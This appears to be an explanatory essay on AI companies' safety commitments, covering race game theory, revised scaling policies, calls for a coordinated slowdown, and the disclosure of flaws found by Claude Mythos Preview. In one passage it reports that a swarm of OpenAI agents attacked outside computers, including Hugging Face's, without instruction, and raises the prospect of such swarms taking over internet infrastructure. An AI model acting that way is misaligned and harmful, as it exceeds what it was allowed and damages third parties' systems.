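Google published a 14-page model card for Argon and a 217-page safety report. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, approved of the format but found the report frustrating because it gave many scores without enough explanation to interpret them, and it switched between older models for comparison so that Argon always came out ahead. The model card's summary of red-teaming reports that the results met Google's thresholds for launch, but not how hard the tests were. Still, this is an improvement on eighteen months earlier, when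 the complaint was that there was no report.

Developers now normally publish some kind of card. Free Systems' site *Model Cards* compares 28 cards from nine developers, including Mistral and DeepSeek, which have no safety framework. All but one of the cards are dated between August 2025 and September 2026.

### Did the promises change anything?

A company that keeps a promise may have intended to do the same thing anyway. To find out whether promises changed conduct, a researcher would have to compare companies' conduct before and after they signed, and with that of similar companies that did not sign. No published study appears to have done this for AI developers. Wang and colleagues measured conduct only once, and noted in 2025 that there was little evidence on how well voluntary or mandatory approaches work.

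The researchers' results are compatible with the promises having had no effect. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, and those that signed that September scored 45 percent. The researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better, though that group may also have taken its promises more seriously or had slightly more time. Four of its members founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month they signed. OpenAI was also publishing safety research years before the White House asked for it, as the GPT-2 episode shows.

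System cards are weak evidence for the same reason. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Thinking Machines signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, yet all three appear on the Free Systems site. Customers want to know what a model can do, rivals publish cards, and some laws now require disclosure. Any of these could explain Google's improvement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Argon.

The best evidence that the promises had an effect is the growth in safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. METR compared three in August 2024 and 12 in December 2025. New laws can explain only part of this growth. California did not pass its law until September 2025, but 11 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework by that March, a month after the Seoul deadline, if xAI's draft counts. Some of them, such as Naver and G42, had no obvious commercial reason to write a policy on catastrophic risk in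 the winter of 2024–25, so the deadline probably prompted them to do it.

Getting a company to write a policy is easier than getting it to delay a product. To show that the Seoul commitments caused a delay, someone would need to find a model that a company tested for longer, or held back, because it had signed them. OpenAI's statements about GPT-6.1 Astra referred to its own safety and alignment standards, which it might have applied even without the Seoul summit.

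## Why do promises weaken under competition?

A company can promise in good faith to test carefully and then change its mind when a rival is close behind, because it bears the losses from a delay while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know about it. Whether it changes its mind depends on how much it gains by releasing first and how much an accident would hurt it.

### A game with two developers

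Suppose two developers are about to release similar models. If they release at the same time, each earns 7, in invented units. If one releases first, it earns 10 and the other earns 4. A developer can gain time by cutting its testing, but each one that does adds an independent 20 percent chance of an accident. An accident costs each developer 10, because customers and governments lose confidence in the whole industry, and a second accident does no further damage.

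If both developers test fully, each gets 7. If only one cuts its testing, it releases first and earns 10, but there is a 20 percent chance of an accident in which each developer loses 10. That is an expected loss of 2, which leaves it with 8. Its rival earns 4 and has the same expected loss, which leaves 2. If both cut their testing, neither gains a lead, and the chance of at least one accident is 36 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Each then gets 7 minus an expected loss of 3.6, or 3.4.

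| Cost of an accident to each developer | A developer's choice | Its result if the rival tests | Its result if the rival cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Test | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | Cut | 8 | 3.4 |
| 17 | Test | 7 | 0.6 |
| 17 | Cut | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| 20 | Test | 7 | 0 |
| 20 | Cut | 6 | −0.2 |

At a cost of 10, each developer does better by cutting testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut and get 3.4 each, although they would get 7 each if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to test doesn't solve it, because a company still gains by breaking the promise.

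At a cost of 20, testing pays better whatever the rival does, and the developers don't need a promise.

Between about 15 and 19, the better choice depends on whether the rival will test. At 17, a developer should test if it thinks the rival is at least 41 percent likely to test too. Promises are most useful in this range, as long as the rival believes them.

The game includes only the developers' own losses. If each developer loses 10 in an accident and the public loses 1,000, the developers still cut. Anything that makes developers bear more of the harm they cause, such as legal liability, moves them towards the bottom of the table.

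*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, developers race for a large first prize however bad the shared catastrophe would be. The invented game has a different result because a developer that tests removes its own 20 percent of the risk. If the danger instead comes from whoever releases first, and a rival is sure to release if this company waits, the company faces the same catastrophe either way. The size of the catastrophe then makes no difference to its choice, and only the prize matters. Much of the argument about companies' safety frameworks is about which description is more accurate.

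*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes rivals more likely to race too, and that people overestimate the gains from winning. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If the paper is right, racing can be a mistake even for someone who cares only about their own interests.

### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

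In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race with any number of teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a range, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

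Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity, and ranges from as good as its own success at zero enmity to as bad as a disaster at full enmity. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do.

The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2.

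| What each team knows | Two teams, half enmity | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 42% | 67% |

Hostility and extra competitors make the race more dangerous, as expected. More surprisingly, so does information about rivals' capabilities. When every team's capability is public, the leader can see how careful it can be without letting the runner-up overtake it. At full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to cut safety, because doing so may be unnecessary or may not be enough to win.

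The model has two exceptions. When enmity between teams is low and shortcuts help a lot, it can be safer for all teams' capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own, although it is always safest if no team knows any capability, including its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than shortcuts.

This finding complicates the duty to disclose, because rivals can learn from high scores in a system card how far behind they are. But the model leaves out customers, regulators and outside evaluators, who could use the same information to demand more caution. The finding is a reason to think carefully about publishing capability results, and it doesn't justify a company hiding how it tests or protects its AI systems.

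### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. Four of them correspond to the results in the two-developer game, where an accident costs 10:

- **Shared upside:** both gain more when both are careful, so the 7 is higher.
- **Low exposure:** a careful company loses less if its rival is careless, so the 2 is higher.
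- **Low advantage:** a careless company gains less from a careful rival, so the 8 is lower.
- **Shared downside:** both lose more when both are careless, so the 3.4 is lower.

The fifth is high trust, meaning that each company thinks the other will probably cooperate. Trust can decide the outcome when the cost is 17, but trust alone isn't enough when the cost is 10, because a company then does better by cutting even if its rival is certain to test.

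Askell and colleagues also think some rivalry rests on correctable mistakes, such as ignoring safety risks or caring too much about relative gains. A developer that wants only to beat its rival would rather get 8 while the rival gets 2 than have both get 7. One that cares about its own total has much less reason to cheat, because it would gain only 1, and a modest penalty would be enough to stop it.

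Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a procedure for cooperation. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and one whose model fails pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, which pause similar work too. They study the capability, add precautions, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. Because the others also pause, the company that finds the danger doesn't fall behind by reporting it. The competitor clauses that developers have actually written do the opposite, since they let one company relax its safeguards when another is careless.

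### How companies rewrote their frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set fixed limits that applied regardless of what rivals did. After safeguards, a model had to score "medium" or lower to be released and "high" or lower to be developed further.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that an unprotected rival model would already have raised the risk to the world, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. In 2026 OpenAI added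 its separate Frontier Governance Framework and a safety review before each stage of a model's life.

The conditions make the clause better than a right to copy the least careful company. But the requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards. The condition on overall risk is stricter, although OpenAI judges its own compliance.

Anthropic has made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a new model matched one that needed stronger security, and that security was not ready, Anthropic said "we will pause training until we have implemented" it. If temporary measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw a released model or even delete its weights.

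Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could greatly speed up research, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states could not use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On its own, it plans to carry out ambitious security research, log its important development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results.

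It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, such as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
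- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but might not delay.

These promises don't cover a close race with at least one careless or secretive rival, which is when the race models predict the most danger. Even if a careful rival keeps its safety work private, Anthropic may lack the strong evidence that would oblige it to wait. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still included the appendix on competitors.

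The new policy also added duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If the company justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge when its models pose a serious risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

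Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the total risk depends on many developers. It wrote that if one stops while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

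In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. And one company might not be able to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and said it would likely need government help.

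Google DeepMind moved in the same direction a year earlier. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it planned to pause deployment or development, or add further protocols, if a model neared a threshold before the protections were ready. In the February 2025 revision, it warned that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers did too. It explained that one company's security does much less for society if others leave equally capable models unprotected.

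Meta built the comparison with rivals into its thresholds. Under its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan and the company could not reduce the risk. Because Meta measured the risk that its model added to existing technology, a model that helps with an attack may not meet this threshold if people can already get the same help elsewhere.

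### Did Anthropic move the goalposts?

Critics accuse Anthropic of dropping its best-known promise just as it began to matter. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the company has basically given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable. He appreciates its honesty and thinks openly abandoning the promise was much better than quietly breaking it before a release. But a company that has withdrawn one promise will find it harder to persuade rivals to rely on the next, and the two-developer game shows how much that can matter.

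Anthropic's defenders can reply that the old promise always had an exception. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

A similar dispute arose in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Participants disagreed about whether Karnofsky's essay on if-then commitments meant that a company should delay even if its rivals did not. One pointed out that Karnofsky expected results mainly through government policy and discussed escape clauses. Another thought it would be strange to read "if needed, we will delay" as including the exception "unless others do not".

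Anyone who read the whole of Anthropic's original policy could have found the exception in a footnote, but Anthropic presented the pause as the rule, and an ordinary reader would have expected the company to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready. The new version made that exception the company's general approach.

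The stronger defence is that keeping the promise could make things worse. Suppose Anthropic stops development for six months and a less careful company takes its place. The world gets an equally dangerous model with worse safeguards, and Anthropic has less money for safety research and less influence over governments. A board member made a similar case for flexibility in telling critics that the company should not be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

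This defence works only if the rival is close enough to take the lead, less careful than Anthropic, and unlikely to slow down in response. If the rival is equally careful, little is lost when it takes the lead. If it is a year behind, Anthropic could pause for six months and still be ahead. Every leading company can also tell itself that it is the responsible one.

The timing of the change is hard to defend on these grounds alone. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and it had found its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons affordable. It gave up the promise before anyone had shown that keeping it would let a reckless rival take the lead. Anthropic could fairly answer that it is better to change a rule before a crisis than during one. That answer would have been more convincing if the company had kept the old promise for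 the safeguards it could manage alone.

Anthropic's example also matters more than most. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first, so Anthropic could presumably lead others away from caution too.

The new promises may already face a test. After METR's November report on research speed at Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even if Anthropic's models count as highly capable, it must delay only when it has a clear lead or knows that all its close competitors are careful. Probably neither condition holds, because OpenAI is close behind and most companies' safety evidence is incomplete.

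### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

Anthropic has still slowed down somewhat and asked others to do the same. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers, including Hugging Face's, without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery.

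His plan had three steps with different conditions. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees' access, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, though legal obstacles meant that some of this would need government support. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, if they could check compliance.

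Amodei did not want the slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supported limits on China's access to advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all agreed with Amodei's proposal within hours. Altman promised to adopt the outside evaluators too. But Musk expected research to continue and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would be a much smaller change than Amodei proposed, since companies could still use more powerful models internally to build the next ones.

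Governments were less willing. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reported that Trump dismissed the concerns and told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". According to the blogger Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's conditions gave China some reason to think so, because they combined a request for cooperation with tighter limits on its chips.

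*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI progress. Amodei still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, valued the technology's benefits and thought people could build it safely.

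Anthropic also took some steps alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei wants a standard wait of 60 to 90 days. The company postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. OpenAI also paused some training in 2026.

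The two-developer game would predict the gap between 14 days and 60. A company can tolerate a short delay even if its rivals don't delay, but it wants them to be required to match a long one.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company had also told investors in October, before its stock-market listing, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. As the post acknowledges, a false statement to investors could have had legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did delay. How much the delay set the company back is harder to know, because it released Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that autumn.

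The blog also criticises a pledge Anthropic made in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. Such a pledge commits the company to nothing if one rival is certain to refuse. It could still be useful if enough companies made it and outsiders could check whether they had slowed down, which is why the embedded evaluators matter. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomed the evaluators but thought companies were not giving them the full access promised. He also wanted Amodei to say directly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

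### What other industries managed

Chemical companies faced a similar problem after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. One company's accident had damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes, and required its members to take part, but it did not originally require outside inspections.

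Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of the Responsible Care programme from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, poor performers can join such a programme and benefit from its reputation without making the improvements it calls for. They could not rule out that Responsible Care also improved non-members' conduct, or helped with things other than emissions.

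Competition can also weaken safety at a company that inspectors already watch. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

American nuclear operators did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. INPO shares its ratings with the companies' chief executives, so a badly run plant embarrasses its owner in front of its peers. The ratings also affect what plants pay for insurance. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down.

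Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how much the regulator's backing mattered to INPO at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

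Nuclear operators also had an easier problem than AI developers. Most were regional monopolies that could not take one another's customers, so a careful operator lost little to a careless one. They knew, too, that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. Frontier developers may share that fear since the Hugging Face attack, but they compete for the same customers, and no American regulator can yet shut one down as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down Peach Bottom.

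## When should a dangerous capability be withheld, and who should be told?

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model usually has some time before a rival finds the same thing. It can use that time to warn people, but the details defenders need to act on a warning also help attackers. Anthropic had to decide how much to disclose three times in 2026, the last time together with OpenAI, and disclosed a different amount each time.

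### Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software.

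Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the company's reasons for withholding the model from general release. The model was better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people, and the company did not yet have safeguards that could block the dangerous uses. It also expected similar models to spread soon, perhaps to people who cared less about safety, so it wanted defenders to have a head start.

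Anthropic reported software flaws privately to the maintainers and discussed Claude Mythos Preview's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials. It published a 244-page system card and technical details of some flaws that maintainers had already repaired. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling.

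For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a hash, a string of characters computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work back from the hash to a detailed description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed.

The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

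On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it chose them because a successful attack on the code of any one of them could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the newcomers were vendors whose code other companies and governments rely on. Anthropic also brought in industries it had mostly left out in April, such as power, water and healthcare. Every newcomer had to meet its security requirements first. Anthropic declined to name the newcomers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how it applied its criteria.

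No one has published a total for the repairs. In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but it gave few repair figures for the partners' own software. One exception was Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

Repairs are better documented for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 repairs, according to dashboard figures copied by the security site Openwall (2026). By November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reports and 629 repairs. The share repaired had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog had also grown, because maintainers repaired about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that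 pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

That estimate is rough because some repairs go unnoticed, and because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of them may be wrong. But the shortage of people is real, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design repairs.

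Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, made the only detailed outside check of these figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's published ledger, when Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Anthropic disclosed in *About this dashboard* (2026) that it lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many of its reports were duplicates.

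### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signatures in use now, and entered it in a competition held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview found an attack that halved its effective key strength. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

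According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, asked academics to confirm the result, and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On July 28 it published the full attack with a program that demonstrates it, and the news went to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. A repair would have made the scheme too large or too slow to compete, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

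Anthropic could publish everything because no product used HAWK. Anthropic ended its account with the harder question of what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in cryptography that people already relied on.

### The December statement

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that each had independently discovered, while testing unreleased models, that part of the encryption used across the internet is weaker than people thought. The weaknesses come from the mathematics itself, so they have always been there. The companies wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates of discovery.

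They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) warned of a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, and called for a faster move to the new standards. A few others also knew more than the public, including Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare. He wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that he could not yet give all the details, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*.

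So the public learned what to do and how urgent it was, but not what was broken. The companies explained that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were strengthening safeguards to stop those models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also rescheduled the move of their own systems to the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

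### What separates the cases

| | Flaws found with Mythos Preview | HAWK | December weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a repair exist? | Someone must write one for each flaw | Withdraw the scheme | Yes, the post-quantum standards |
| How long does it take? | Two weeks on average for a serious flaw, but most reports are still waiting | One day | Months for the two companies, years for most governments |
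| How soon might others find it? | Some already had | As soon as they had a similar model and looked | Two companies already had |
| Can outsiders check the claim? | Partly, once Anthropic publishes the details | Yes | Only those who were briefed |

Secrecy works if defenders finish the repair before an attacker finds the flaw independently. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding it each month, a figure invented for illustration. If the repair takes one month, secrecy has a 5 percent chance of failing. If it takes seven months, roughly the time the two companies have given themselves, the chance is 30 percent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to complete their highest-priority changes by January 1, 2031. If the repair takes until then, the chance is 92 percent.

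If a flaw is quick to repair, a developer can therefore keep it secret until it is repaired, then publish the details. If the repair takes years, the secret may not last, so the developer has to tell people to start the repair while withholding the method. This is a good defence of the December statement. If nobody uses the flawed product, there is little reason to delay publication once its designers have had time to respond.

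The chance that someone else will rediscover a flaw probably rises every month as models improve. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck cites another in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for which the security company AISLE supplied a repair well before Anthropic's report. The strongest evidence came from the companies themselves in December, when two laboratories separately found the same weakness, which suggests that a third could find it too.

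Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the time maintainers have before Anthropic publishes a flaw. Until the end of 2026, they get 90 days. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, Anthropic will aim for 30 days if they are serious and 45 if they are not, or less if a repair comes sooner. Shorter deadlines make sense if others find the same flaws quickly, but they are hard on volunteers who have already asked for more time. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days.

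A late warning about weak encryption can also do permanent harm, because someone who copies encrypted files today can read them after learning how to break the encryption. A hospital or embassy whose secrets must last for decades puts more of them at risk every month it keeps using the weak method, even if the attack stays secret until 2031.

### Checking a claim that is partly secret

The attack on HAWK was easy to check. As the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Subtler results take much longer to check. In July Anthropic also published an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

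Anthropic's published hashes can be checked only later. They can show that the company had written down a finding by a certain date, but not that the flaw was real or serious. They also protect only text that is hard to guess. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that in November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed on an Anthropic paper, posted a hash of its title, and people had recovered the title by the next morning.

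That paper was one of four on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The four papers are unrelated to the December weaknesses, but their disclosure shows what can go wrong when a company tells a few people before everyone else. Anthropic had sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. Word spread after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). On November 29 an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 researchers who advise on how to disclose such discoveries. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), and some readers concluded that Anthropic had broken something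 important.

The papers came out the next day, and the attack they described would not work on any real system. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, complained of an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and asked why it was "up to random folks like me to post assurance". Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) put more of the blame on commentators who would not wait, and praised the review group.

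Kobeissi has the better argument. Anthropic could have announced early that no system in use was at risk, which would have revealed almost nothing to attackers. But if a company gives this reassurance whenever it is true, its silence at other times suggests that a system is at risk. The December statement avoided this problem by describing the level of danger and the remedy even though the news was bad.

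The review group also wants AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent attacking each one. Chris Peikert, a member of the group, had already asked them to report failed attacks. Such reports would help engineers choose which systems to rely on. But a system's absence from the list could suggest that it had been broken, so a company with a secret like the December one would have to share the list privately.

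### Who should hear first

People who can fix the problem have the strongest claim to be told, followed by those whose systems many others depend on. Recipients must also be able to keep the information safe, and at least one should be competent to check the claim and have nothing to gain from it. Anthropic's criteria for Project Glasswing cover the first three considerations. The review group and the British agency came closest to providing the independent check. Smout reports in *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters the December discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in use.

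Recipients gain an advantage over those left out. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with other security companies that had to wait. Advance knowledge of a cryptographic result is also worth money to anyone who trades cryptocurrencies. Some members of the review group have ties to the cryptocurrency industry, though nobody has shown that a recipient misused what they knew.

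Anthropic replies that its partners' software protects billions of other people, and that it shares what it learns. It has released a scanning tool that uses its public models, and has given some of Project Glasswing's tools to other security teams on request. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which is fairer than having to wait for an invitation. But as long as a company chooses the recipients, it decides which of its customers' rivals must wait.

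Small organisations and foreign governments have waited longest. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted about 200. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was the first EU body to get access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), about eight weeks after the American launch partners. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reported that the countries added in June were friendly to the United States. Anthropic is open about this preference, and wrote in April that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

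This matters less than it seems to for shared software, because a repair to Linux protects any organisation that installs it, whether an American bank or a Brazilian hospital. It matters more for software that an organisation wrote for itself, because nobody else will scan it.

Telling one government first creates a further problem when the secret is about encryption. The NSA protects American networks and also spies on foreign ones, so it could use an undisclosed weakness for either purpose. Even in Washington, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with both companies hours before Anthropic released the lattice papers, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Advice that everyone can follow reduces the unfairness, and the December statement gave every country the same advice.

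The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, to leave the work to small teams that coordinate with the agency. The companies replied that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The two companies' separate discoveries support this argument, but any new attack they find could also be stolen, which is a reason to keep the teams small.

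### Danger as advertising

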